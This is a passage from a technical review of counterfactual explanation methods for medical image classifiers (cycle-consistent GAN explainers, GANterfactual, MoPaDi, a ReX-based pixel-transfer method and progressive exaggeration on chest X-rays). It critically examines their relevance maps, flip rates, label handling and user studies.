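All four losses have equal weight, and their sum does not require the prediction to flip. A generator stops changing a nodule when further changes would raise the other three losses combined by more than they lower the activation loss. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports results with any of the losses removed, so it is unknown how much each contributes in practice.

### From two redrawn scans to one map

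Katzmann and colleagues reduce the two redrawn scans to a single relevance map $R$. They first measure how much each generator changed every pixel, then subtract one result from the other:

$$\Delta^+ = |G^+(x) - x|, \qquad \Delta^- = |G^-(x) - x|, \qquad R = \Delta^- - \Delta^+$$

Their reasoning is that if a region must change a lot to make the nodule look benign to the classifier, it had been counting towards malignancy. $R is positive in these regions, and the map is red. The reverse holds for regions that must change a lot to make the nodule look malignant, so $R$ is negative and the map is blue. The breast images use the same subtraction, but with a patch-wise structural difference instead of the absolute difference.

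In this example with invented pixel values, the classifier's malignancy output rises with the brightness of three spots and does not depend on that of a fourth. The lowering generator sets the brightness of each of the three spots to 0.30, and the raising generator sets it to 0.70.

| Spot | Original | Lowered | Raised | $\Delta^-$ | $\Delta^+$ | $R$ | Raised minus lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
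| Nodule margin | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 | +0.30 | 0.40 |
| Tissue beside the nodule | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Nodule centre | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Distant lung | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin comes out red and the tissue beside the nodule blue, as intended. But the centre of the nodule gets the same value as the distant lung, because both generators changed it by 0.20, in opposite directions, and the subtraction cancelled the two changes. The map would be blank there even if the classifier depended on the centre more than on anything else in the scan.

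$R$ indicates which class a region favours, so it can be small for a region that matters a great deal but favours neither. Katzmann and colleagues call it "an immediate indicator of decision relevance", although they mention that it is small where a region would need equal modification for both classes.

A simple case shows when the cancellation occurs. Suppose a classifier looks only at the brightness $v$ of the nodule's centre. It computes a score $s = w(v - 0.5)$ and turns it into a probability, with a score of 0 giving 0.50. If the generators push the score to $T$ and $-T$, the changes in brightness they need are

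$$\Delta^- = \frac{T + s}{w}, \qquad \Delta^+ = \frac{T - s}{w}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{2s}{w}$$

as long as $s$ lies between $-T$ and $T$. Let $w$ be 10 and $T$ be 2. A nodule with an output of 0.82 has a score of 1.5, and its centre gets an $R$ of 0.30. A nodule with an output of 0.50 has a score of 0, and its centre gets an $R$ of 0. The classifier used the centre and nothing else in both cases. The map fades as the prediction approaches 50%, which is where a radiologist has most reason to ask what the classifier is responding to.

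Because $w$ is in the denominator, a deeper red can also mean that brightness has a weaker influence on the classifier. If the classifier responds half as strongly to brightness, with $w = 5$, the generators must change the brightness further to get the same result, and $R$ for the nodule at 0.82 is 0.60. These formulas describe a tendency, not exact values, because real generators balance several losses and do not push every nodule to a fixed score.

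The preprint that Katzmann and colleagues posted in October 2020 defined the map differently, as $R = G^+(x) - G^-(x)$ (last column of the table). With this definition, opposite changes add up, and the centre of the nodule is as visible as the margin. The map is zero only where both versions have the same brightness. This makes sense, because a change common to both cannot explain why the classifier scores them differently. But the sign now shows only which version is brighter. Where darkening makes a nodule look malignant, the map would be negative, so red and blue could not stand for malignant and benign, as they are meant to in the preprint's caption. The published definition gives the colours that meaning, but it lets opposite changes cancel. Showing $\Delta^-$ and $\Delta^+$ side by side would avoid both problems.

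The preprint and the published paper report identical lung ratings but define the map differently, so it is unclear which map the raters saw.

### The classifiers and their images

The lung nodules came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans. Katzmann and colleagues kept nodules that at least three radiologists had annotated. They labelled a nodule malignant if the radiologists' median rating on a five-point malignancy scale was above 3 and benign if it was below 3. They discarded nodules with a median of exactly 3, leaving 348 malignant and 424 benign nodules, 772 in total. The labels are therefore radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results, and the most doubtful nodules are missing. Each image is a single slice of 64 × 64 pixels covering 45 × 45 mm around the nodule. This tight crop removes many shortcuts a classifier could use, such as tubes or printed text elsewhere in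 the scan, but not a scanner's noise pattern.

The ultrasound images came from BreastMNIST, a 780-image dataset in a collection of small, standardised medical images for comparing algorithms. In *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon*, Yang, Shi and Ni (2020) describe shrinking each image from 500 × 500 pixels to 28 × 28. That leaves 784 pixels out of 250,000, so fine detail at the edge of a lump is lost before the image reaches the classifier or any rater.

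For comparison, Katzmann and colleagues added everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour images. They used the two pairs of classes that their classifier confused most, cats with dogs and trucks with cars. A small network with four convolutional blocks classified the nodules, a ResNet classified the ultrasound images, and EfficientNet, a larger pretrained network, classified the photographs.

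| Task | Accuracy | Mean output, original | After lowering | After raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 80.9% | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.820 |
| Breast ultrasound | 80.2% | 0.656 | 0.337 | 0.871 |
| Cats and dogs | 93.7% | 0.504 | 0.152 | 0.920 |
| Trucks and cars | 98.0% | 0.491 | 0.179 | 0.863 |

The breast classifier is weaker than it appears from its accuracy. Of the 156 test images, 114 belong to the larger class, so a classifier that always guessed that class would be right 73% of the time. The four ResNets that Yang and colleagues trained on the same data reached accuracies between 83% and 88%.

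### The check on the classifier's output

The last three columns of the table are the only evidence that the generators affect the classifier's output. Katzmann and colleagues ran the test images through both generators, fed the results to the classifier and averaged its outputs. Every average shifted in the intended direction, with $p$ below 0.00001 for each shift. The generators had not trained on these images, so at least some of what they learned carries over to new patients.

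But these averages do not give the flip rate. Suppose the classifier called 110 of the 235 test nodules malignant, with a mean output of 0.78, and the other 125 benign, with a mean of 0.20. The overall mean is 0.47. If the lowering generator then brings the 110 down to a mean of 0.56 and the 125 down to 0.05, the overall mean falls to 0.29, as in the table, yet all 110 could still be above 0.5. The overall mean could also be 0.29 if most of the 110 had flipped.

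The published confidence interval shows that the lowering generator did not succeed every time. An interval from 0.250 to 0.330 for the mean of 235 outputs implies that they have a standard deviation of about 0.31. If all the outputs had ended at or below 0.5 with a mean $m$ of 0.289, their standard deviation could not be larger than

$$\sqrt{m(0.5 - m)} \approx 0.25$$

Some nodules therefore stayed above 0.5. The same calculation for the lowered breast images gives about 0.28 against a limit of 0.23, so the generator failed on some of those too. It is impossible to tell how many from the published figures.

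The check also applies only to the redrawn images, not the relevance maps. Katzmann and colleagues write that the classifier's output changed when the highlighted regions did, but they never changed those regions alone. They fed the classifier the whole redrawn scan, including every change that had cancelled out of the map. A direct test would have been to copy only the red regions from the lowered version into the original and measure how much of the drop in output remained.

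Even for the redrawn images, a shift in the output is a modest result, because the activation loss trained the generators to produce it. Invisible noise designed to fool the classifier would also shift the output. The discriminator makes such noise less likely, but nobody examined whether the visible changes or faint ones moved the output.

### Which breast images count as positive

Katzmann and colleagues count 570 of the 780 breast images as positive and 210 as negative. They report the mean output for these images as a "malignancy rating", and Katzmann's thesis labels the 456 positive images in the training and validation set as malignant. This contradicts the dataset's documentation, in which Yang and colleagues merged the normal and benign images into a positive class and labelled the malignant images negative. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) use the same labels in *MedMNIST v2*, for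 the later edition of the collection.

Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions the discrepancy, which can be seen only by comparing the two sets of documents. If Katzmann and colleagues used the labels as supplied, as their counts suggest, several of their results mean something different. The sensitivity of 0.921 is then the share of harmless images that the classifier recognised, and the specificity of 0.477 is the share of cancers it recognised, about 20 of the 42 in the test set. They attribute the gap between the two figures to class imbalance and consider the classifier a reasonable basis for explanation, but a classifier that misses more than half the cancers would be a poor one for any clinic.

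The generators and the colours would be reversed too. The generator that supposedly raises malignancy would make images look more benign to the classifier, and the red regions, captioned as indicating malignancy, would indicate the opposite. Yet experienced raters gave these maps good marks for making sense. They may have looked mostly at where the colours were and paid little attention to which colours they were, or the images may have been too coarse for anyone to judge. Or the team may have corrected the colours for the questionnaire without saying so. The ratings could not show that the colours were right, but the comparison with other methods might still hold, since all of them explained the same classifier and would have had the same reversal.

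### What the raters preferred

Eight medical engineers rated the lung maps. They had developed medical algorithms for 6.5 years on average, but they were not radiologists. Eleven people with experience in processing or assessing medical images rated the breast maps in an online survey. Nine others rated the maps for cats and dogs, and six rated those for trucks and cars. These last two groups didn't need any special experience.

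Each rater saw 24 images, 12 from each class, with explanations from the cycle-consistent explainer and three other methods, DeepSHAP, DeepTaylor and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation). Those three produce saliency maps by dividing the classifier's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. A program shuffled the maps so that raters did not know which method had produced each one. The raters scored each map from −4 to 4 on three questions, in effect whether it looked reasonable at a glance, whether it made sense for the task, and whether it looked good.

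The study compared four kinds of heat map, each shown as a coloured overlay on the original image. The raters did not compare the patient's scan with the redrawn versions, so the study did not test the main appeal of generated images, which is that they show what changed as well as where.

| Images | Method | Reasonable at a glance | Makes sense | Looks good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | Katzmann and colleagues | 1.92 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
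| | DeepTaylor | −1.52 | −1.72 | −0.85 |
| Breast ultrasound | Katzmann and colleagues | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| | DeepTaylor | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Cats and dogs | Katzmann and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| | DeepTaylor | 1.91 | 2.16 | 0.70 |
| Trucks and cars | Katzmann and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| | DeepTaylor | 2.43 | 2.70 | 1.75 |

DeepSHAP and LRP had negative average scores on every question for every set of images. On the medical images, the new method scored higher than both on every question, and every difference was statistically significant.

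The comparison with DeepTaylor is less clear. On the lung nodules, the new method was significantly better on the first two questions but not on image quality ($p = 0.13$). On the breast images, none of the three differences was significant, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the method "clearly outperformed existing approaches on the medical imaging datasets" is too strong for those results. On the photographs, DeepTaylor came first on all three questions, but again not significantly. Groups of six to eleven raters are large enough to establish only large differences.

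Katzmann and colleagues also had to train several breast classifiers before DeepTaylor would produce explanations. This makes DeepTaylor less practical, and it means the comparison used a classifier on which DeepTaylor happened to work.

### Why the ratings measure plausibility

The raters did not know what the classifier used, so their scores measure how plausible the maps are, not how faithful. The scores also suggest that the three questions mostly measured the same thing. A principal component analysis, which looks for common factors behind several measurements, found that a single factor accounted for 84.6% of the variance on the lung images and 86.5% on the breast images. All three questions contributed to it. Katzmann and colleagues call it a general factor of preferability and conclude that explainer design should take all three qualities into account. A simpler reading is that raters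 who liked a map gave it good marks for everything. If "makes sense" had captured something about the classifier, it should have correlated less strongly with "looks reasonable", but the correlation on the lung images was 0.86.

Raters agreed little about the image quality of the cat and dog photographs, with an average correlation of 0.09, because some preferred sparse markings and others preferred fully coloured ones. Agreement was higher on the medical images, at 0.56 to 0.64 for the lung and 0.39 to 0.46 for the breast. But raters would agree just as much if they all shared the same mistaken idea of what the classifier was doing.

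In his thesis, Katzmann defends human judgement as the standard for explanations. He imagines a classifier that detects pedestrians in a photograph of Times Square. It might recognise their bodies, their shadows, or Times Square itself, which is usually crowded in daytime. A map of the last strategy would highlight the square and the sky. He concludes that "the perfect explanation is the one which is best understood by a human observer". For a developer, however, the map of the square and sky would be the most valuable of the three, because it shows that the classifier would report pedestrians in an empty square. Under Katzmann's standard, that map would rank below one that highlighted the people, even if the classifier had ignored the people.

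The same disagreement affects how to read the competing methods' poor scores. Katzmann points out that these methods follow the network's weights exactly, so their maps become noisy when a classifier has learned from few images. He treats the noise as a defect of the explanation, but it could accurately reflect a noisy rule that the classifier learned from 537 nodules. The new method's maps are smoother partly because a discriminator rules out unrealistic changes, whatever the classifier responds to. DeepTaylor's lead on the photographs fits this reading, because the classifiers there were far more accurate and had learned from thousands of images per class. Katzmann and colleagues also attribute that lead to the variety of the photographs, which makes them hard for their generators to redraw convincingly. The study cannot decide between these explanations because it never measured how faithful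 any of the four methods was.

Katzmann and colleagues also showed the raters only correctly classified images, so that nobody would mark an explanation down for the classifier's mistake. This is fair to the explainers, but it leaves out the cases that matter most to a clinician. It also favours plausible maps, because on a correctly classified nodule, the rater's own reasons at least support the same answer the classifier gave.

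The paper shows four misclassified images, two from the breast set and two of cats and dogs. Katzmann and colleagues observe that their maps distinguish regions that support the prediction from regions that count against it, while DeepTaylor tends to mark every relevant region as supporting the wrong prediction. If this held generally, a radiologist could see when part of a scan counted against the classifier's prediction, but the evidence so far is four images that no rater scored.

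### Limits that Katzmann and colleagues acknowledge

Katzmann and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can only be as good as the trained generators, and that there is no established way to tell when the generators have finished training, especially in terms of explanation quality. They recommend the method for finished classifiers, not for quick experiments during development, because training takes a lot of computing power, which increases with image size. Since the generators learn from one particular classifier, an updated classifier would need new generators.

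The method handles only two classes. It might be extended, but explaining a classifier that distinguishes five kinds of lung disease would require a different arrangement of generators and a different map. Katzmann and colleagues also concede that they had few raters and that their ratings on the medical images, between 1.04 and 1.92 out of 4, leave room for improvement.

In his thesis, Katzmann asks for a larger study in a radiological setting. He also suggests comparing the regions that matter to the classifier with regions that radiologists mark without seeing the map. This would prevent an attractive map from influencing the raters, but it would still measure agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness to the classifier.

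## GANterfactual on pneumonia X-rays and a 2026 comparison on brain and skin images

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes an explainer designed for people without medical training, who cannot tell from a heat map why a highlighted part of the lung matters. Like the lung-nodule explainer, it trains the two generators of a CycleGAN against a fixed classifier. But it shows the user the altered X-ray itself, and its generators learn from two labelled sets of images instead of one mixed pool.

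### Healthy and clouded lungs

The X-rays come from a pneumonia-detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America. Its labels were "Normal", "Lung Opacity" (a cloudy area in the lung), and a third class for chests that are abnormal but show no opacity. Mertes and colleagues dropped the third class and treated opacity as pneumonia, which left 8,851 normal X-rays and 6,012 with opacity. Their classifier, an early image network called AlexNet, reached 91.7% accuracy on the test images. They chose not to tune it further, because an explanation method should also work on a classifier's mistakes.

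One generator, $G$, turns normal X-rays into clouded ones, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. Each discriminator compares the output with real X-rays that have the target label. Mertes and colleagues then add a loss for the classifier's answer. With $C$ as the pair of probabilities for normal and pneumonia, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{counter} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1)^T \rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0)^T \rVert_2^2$$

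The two probabilities add up to 1, so the loss for each image is $2p^2$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier still gives to the original class. An altered X-ray with $p = 0.82$ gives a loss of 1.34, and one with $p = 0.30$ gives 0.18. The prediction has already flipped at $p = 0.30$, but the loss keeps falling until $p$ reaches 0, so training pushes the generator to change the image further. Mertes and colleagues wanted this because laypeople can see a strong change more easily. They suggest that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would keep the image closer to the original, but they had not tested it thoroughly.

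An identity loss also penalises a generator for changing an X-ray that already belongs to its target set. The cycle loss has a weight of 10, and the identity and classifier losses each have a weight of 1.

With separate sets, the discriminator rewards $G$ for adding clouds even if the classifier doesn't use them, a problem that the mixed pool reduced.

| Test images | Flip rate, GANterfactual | Flip rate, plain CycleGAN |
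|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.77% | 34.58% |
| Lung opacity | 87.19% | 42.43% |
| All 2,972 | 94.68% | 37.75% |

Without the classifier term, more than 60% of the translated X-rays kept their original prediction. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zia, Nisar and Murtaza, 2023) also leaves out the classifier, deliberately, to mark everything abnormal in a scan and not only the parts a classifier responds to. Its maps may help to locate disease, but they can be a poor guide to a particular classifier.

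The high flip rate shows that the added term works, though changes fainter than the visible clouds may have contributed here too. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for about 154 of the 1,202 clouded X-rays. Clearing a lung may be harder than clouding it because the generator has to produce structures that the cloud hides.

### A study with 118 laypeople

Mertes and colleagues recruited 122 people through an online work platform and analysed the answers of 118, eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: altered X-rays, LRP heat maps, or LIME. LIME fits a simple model around a prediction to estimate which patches of the image mattered, and the study highlighted the five patches that mattered most. A slider blended the original X-ray into the altered or highlighted version.

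Participants saw 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier got wrong. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned its actual answer. Afterwards they described what they thought the classifier based its answers on and filled in questionnaires. The table gives the advantage of the altered X-rays as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

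| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Confidence in those predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Describing what it pays attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

People who saw altered X-rays were also more relaxed and less angry than the LRP group, but their difference from the LIME group was not significant. Their extra confidence came from predictions they got right.

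The largest effect, on predicting the classifier's answer, has a simple explanation. An altered X-ray is supposed to move away from the classifier's answer. If the lungs clear as the slider moves, the classifier probably predicted "pneumonia", and if they cloud over, it probably predicted "normal". Anyone who notices this can predict most answers without knowing how the classifier would label a new X-ray. The heat maps didn't reveal the answer in this way, partly because Mertes and colleagues had removed the regions that counted against the prediction, since those regions had confused people in a pilot study. They see the direction of change as a merit of their method, and it is one for explaining a single prediction. But to show whether they had learned anything general, participants would have had to predict the classifier's answers on new X-rays without explanations.

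Another weakness is that participants earned points for written descriptions that mentioned opacity or clear lungs, on the assumption that the classifier used them. Some people in the heat-map groups wrote that it looked at the abdomen, spine or armpits, and earned nothing for those answers. But nobody had checked whether the classifier used those areas. If it did, the heat maps were faithful and participants who understood them got no credit.

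The result for trust is not encouraging either, because the classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the group with altered X-rays did, although it understood the system less well. Mertes and colleagues suspect that this trust was unjustified.

For clinicians, the study shows little more than that people can read this kind of image after a short tutorial. Laypeople depend entirely on the explanation. A radiologist already knows what a clouded lung looks like, so she gains less from seeing one appear, and she can compare the classifier's diagnosis with her own. She might also object to details that laypeople accept, and Mertes and colleagues expect that experts could find the strong changes exaggerated. They asked for participants' own diagnoses only to keep these separate from the predictions, and they do not report whether the explanations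 helped anyone notice a wrong answer.

### MoPaDi, a diffusion model for tissue slides

Many newer explainers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image step by step. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, built one called MoPaDi for microscope slides of tumours. An encoder compresses a small tile of the slide into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to rebuild the tile from $z$ and a noise image $x_T$ computed from the same tile. They then train a classifier on these vectors. To make a counterfactual image, they shift $z$ in the direction that raises the score $s_c$ of the other class, then rebuild the tile:

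$$\hat{z} = z + \alpha k \, \nabla_z s_c(z), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z})$$

Here $k$ is a constant that depends on the vector's length, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They raised $\alpha$ in trial runs on each dataset until most tiles flipped. At the strongest settings they report, the flip rate was 98.8% for two types of lung cancer and about 97% for two types of breast cancer.

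MoPaDi's images look realistic. Four raters, three of them board-certified pathologists, mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones. Žigutytė and colleagues also tested which part of a change moved the classifier, a check missing from the lung-nodule study. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colours, so a classifier may use colour as a shortcut. For a classifier of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, they made two hybrids of each pair of images. One, $x_s$, had the original tissue structure and the new colours, and the other, $x_m$, had the new structure and the original colours. With $x'$ as the full counterfactual image and $f$ as the classifier's score, colour's share of the change is

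$$\phi_{colour} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_s) - f(x) + f(x') - f(x_m)\big]$$

and the structure's share is the rest. When they pushed tiles towards instability, the score rose by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and colour 1.1. The separation of colour from structure is only approximate, but the result does suggest that this classifier relies mostly on the tissue.

### A method without a generator

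Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that GANterfactual and MoPaDi explain one black box with another, so it is unclear which features come from the generator. Their method doesn't train a second network. It copies pixel values from a diseased image into one that the classifier labels as healthy.

A tool called ReX first prepares an explanation for every training image that the classifier classified as positive. ReX divides the image into four parts, blacks out different combinations of them, and records which combinations preserve the positive classification. It subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. It then uses the results to rank the pixels and extracts a small set that is enough for a positive classification when everything else is black. In the more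 successful version of the method, blacking out the set must also change the classification. Kelly and colleagues call such a set a complete explanation.

For a new image with a negative answer, the algorithm does the following:

1. Find the positive training image closest to it.
2. List the brightness values of the pixels in that image's explanation, sorted and without duplicates.
3. Place a small rectangle on the new image, at the position where the explanation was centred in the other image.
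4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier again.
5. If the answer is still negative, take larger steps. If the image moves too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. Once the answer changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.40 and the list runs from 0.55 to 0.80. The pixel first moves towards 0.55 and, if that is not enough, towards the higher values. A user can also choose where to change the image, for example to test whether changing one part of the brain flips the prediction.

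Kelly and colleagues overstate their case when they describe every change as traceable to causal evidence from the classifier. The pixels in a ReX explanation were enough for a positive prediction in their original arrangement. Sorting them into a list discards that arrangement, so the method transfers a range of brightness values but not the shape or texture of a tumour. The experiment does establish, for each altered image, that the particular change flipped the prediction.

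The method also works in only one direction. It could show what would make a healthy-looking scan count as diseased, but it could not help a radiologist who disputes a malignancy score of 0.82.

### How close the altered images were

Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had called negative, correctly or not. An altered image counted as a success if it flipped the prediction and stayed within a chosen distance of the original. They used four distances:

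- L1 adds up the absolute differences between pixels.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squared differences, so it gives extra weight to large changes in single pixels.
- SSIM distance is 1 minus structural similarity, the patch-wise comparison used to train the lung-nodule explainer.
- LPIPS passes both images through a network trained on photographs and compares how its layers respond.

With $a^l_{hw}$ as the normalised activations of layer $l$ at one position, and learned weights $w_l$ that bring the result closer to human judgements of similarity, LPIPS is

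$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot \big(a^l_{hw}(x) - a^l_{hw}(x')\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

All four are 0 for identical images. Kelly and colleagues kept LPIPS out of their algorithm because it is itself a black box, but used it for scoring.

On the MRI slices, their method with complete explanations succeeded in 85% of cases at an LPIPS distance of 0.25 or an SSIM distance of 0.2. On the skin images, it succeeded in 67% of cases at an LPIPS distance of 0.48 or an SSIM distance of 0.21. Their method beat the others at small distances. At larger distances on the skin images, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and a crude method that pastes in the other image's explanation all succeeded more often. The crude method often replaced the entire lesion.

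GANterfactual flipped most predictions, but its images were far from the originals. Kelly and colleagues set the largest allowed L1 and L2 distances so that 99% of all image pairs in the dataset were closer together. On the MRI slices, every GANterfactual image exceeded both limits, so each altered slice was less like its own original than most slices are like each other. GANterfactual's images also resembled one another much more than the originals did, so the generator had learned to turn very different inputs into very similar images.

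### Whether the comparison was fair

A collapse this extreme suggests that GANterfactual had not trained properly, because its cycle loss should prevent it. Kelly and colleagues used the default settings for both rivals. The published GANterfactual settings specify 20 passes through the data with one image at a time, and Mertes and colleagues had 10,403 training X-rays. The MRI collection has only 3,929 slices and the skin collection 1,250 images, so the same 20 passes would mean far fewer training steps. Kelly and colleagues mention another possibility, that the classifiers had learned shortcuts which made the collapse worse. If one simple pattern could change the classification of almost any image, the near-identical outputs would reveal a real property of the classifier.

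GANterfactual is also at a disadvantage because it is trained to make the classifier completely certain of the opposite class, while the rival method stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Some of the difference in distance comes from this training target rather than from the use of a generator. A target of (0.49, 0.51) would have made the comparison fairer.

Default settings are even less suitable for MoPaDi, whose developers chose the strength $\alpha$ separately for each dataset. MoPaDi also uses a classifier trained on its own encoder's features to steer the images it generates. Kelly and colleagues wanted to explain two other, existing classifiers, and they do not report how they connected MoPaDi to them. If MoPaDi used its own classifier, its images explained a different network from the one that scored them.

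A generator that redraws the whole image also adds some distance from the original even when it changes nothing relevant. When Žigutytė and colleagues rebuilt image tiles without intentionally altering them, the average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.17 for bowel cancer and 0.05 for their collection of many cancer types. These numbers do not transfer directly to brain scans, but they show that distance partly measures how well a generator copies. A method that changes only the pixels inside a rectangle avoids this added distance.

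### One black box explained with another

The objection to generators still applies. When Žigutytė and colleagues used MoPaDi to turn images of one type of lung cancer into another, some tiles kept features of the original type even though the classifier's prediction had flipped. They suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features. But MoPaDi may also have been unable to redraw the features that remained, and the images alone don't show which explanation is right.

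The objection does not affect the flip itself, because anyone can put the altered image back into the classifier and check the new prediction, whatever produced the image. *SCALE* (2026), a method for whole tissue slides, does this as its last step, returning the generated tissue to the model that made the original prediction. *CPathOGen* (2026) likewise uses a generator to test separate pathology classifiers. The generator does, however, influence which of the many possible flips a viewer sees.

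The rectangle method also influences the images it produces. They depend on which training image is closest, where that patient's explanation was centred, and the decision to use rectangles and black masks. But these choices are written down as rules, so an auditor can vary them one at a time and see the effect, which nobody can do with the weights of a GAN.

Kelly and colleagues also describe their method as deterministic, unlike generators. But ReX starts from random divisions of the image, so the method is deterministic only once the explanations are stored. MoPaDi is a generator, and once trained it too gives the same output for the same tile and settings.

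### Closeness against realism

Invisible noise could get the best result on a score that favours small changes. Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.002 gives an L2 distance of about 0.8, and such changes can be enough to fool a classifier. Changing a visible square of 20 × 20 pixels by 0.3 in each colour gives about 10. The noisy image is much closer to the original, but a person can learn nothing from it. Kelly and colleagues did not include such an adversarial attack in their comparison, so it is unknown how much of their method's lead it would erase.

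Kelly and colleagues' own edits are visible and use brightness values from real scans, which makes them more informative than noise. But a small patch that flips a prediction may still work for the same reason as an adversarial patch, a local pattern designed to fool a network. Kelly and colleagues argue that exposing such weaknesses is the purpose of an audit. A developer would want to know that a faint rectangle can change a prediction from "no tumour" to "tumour", but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on anything like that rectangle to classify ordinary scans.

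Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, faced the same conflict with retinal images. They want a counterfactual image to be realistic, stay close to the original and flip the prediction with high confidence. They warn that when an ordinary classifier guides a diffusion model and the changes must stay small, the result can look just like the original. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks gives more meaningful guidance but is considerably less accurate. As a compromise, they use the robust classifier's gradient but constrain it to stay within a certain angle of the ordinary classifier's. This makes the images easier to interpret, but what they show now depends partly on a second classifier.

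Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether clinicians consider their images useful. One of their examples suggests that such a study should check whether the images draw attention to the right place. In this example, the classifier missed a tumour in a brain scan, and a small change to the scan is enough to switch its output to "tumour". A clinician who has seen the tumour already knows that the classifier is wrong, and one who has overlooked it would benefit only if the change drew attention to it. However, unless the user picks the location, the algorithm puts the rectangle where the explanation was centred in another image.

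## Step-by-step counterfactual chest X-rays shown to radiology residents

GANterfactual gives the user one X-ray, altered to push the classifier's probability for the opposite class towards 1. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, let the user choose the probability instead. Their explainer takes an X-ray $x$ and a desired probability $c$, and returns an X-ray to which the classifier should assign a probability close to $c$. Running it with $c$ at 0.1, 0.2 and so on produces a series in which the heart might gradually widen as the probability of an enlarged heart rises.

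Singla, Pollack and colleagues introduced the design in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019), where they compared the explainer to a "tuning knob". In that version, the user specified a change in the score, such as an increase of 0.2. In the 2023 version, the user specifies the score itself. The newer method is also designed to better preserve each patient's anatomy and implants, and it was tested in a study with radiology residents.

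### One generator for every target score

An encoder $E$ compresses the X-ray into a code, and a generator $G$ redraws the X-ray from the code and the target:

$$x_c = G(E(x), c)$$

The generator receives $c$ as one of ten equal bins between 0 and 1. Fewer bins would have caused jumps between consecutive images, and the training batches would not have fitted in the graphics card's memory if there were more.

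Singla and colleagues explained a classifier trained on 198,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection whose labels a program extracted from radiology reports. They trained a separate explainer for each of three findings: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and oedema (fluid in the lungs). Given one X-ray with the finding and one without, the classifier scores the one with the finding higher 87% of the time for cardiomegaly, 95% for effusion and 91% for oedema.

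They set three requirements for the altered image, each with its own loss.

It should look like an X-ray. A discriminator checks this, and it also checks whether the image resembles real X-rays in the target bin. For bin $n$ its output is

$$D(x, n) = r(x) + \sum_{i<n} v_i^T \phi(x)$$

where $r(x)$ rates realism, $\phi(x)$ is a list of features the discriminator has learned to extract, and each $v_i$ is a learned set of weights on them. Bins 8 and 9 share every term of the sum except one, so the discriminator expects similar images in neighbouring bins. The real examples for a bin are X-rays that this classifier scored in that range, whatever a doctor thought of them.

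The classifier's output $p$ for the altered image should be close to $c$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no finding it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, c) = p \log\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

With a target of 0.30, an output of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.58 and an output of 0.35 gives a loss of only 0.006. An output of 0.05 overshoots the target and gives a loss of 0.20, whereas GANterfactual's loss would have rewarded it. As with the lung-nodule explainer, training needs the classifier's gradient.

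Finally, the explainer should return the original X-ray when $c$ is the original score $f(x)$. This must work from the original itself and from any altered version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}\big(x,\, I(x, f(x))\big) + \mathcal{L}_{rec}\big(x,\, I(I(x, c), f(x))\big)$$

Here $I(x, c)$ is the explainer's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ measures the difference between two images. A single generator changes the image and then changes it back, and the target score sets the size of each change. This avoids the conflict between the cycle loss and the activation loss in the lung-nodule explainer.

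None of these losses compares the altered X-ray directly with the original. Singla and colleagues describe a counterfactual as the minimum change that flips the decision, but only the round trip back to the original discourages unnecessary changes, and a generator can make a large change that it can still reverse.

### Why pacemakers disappear

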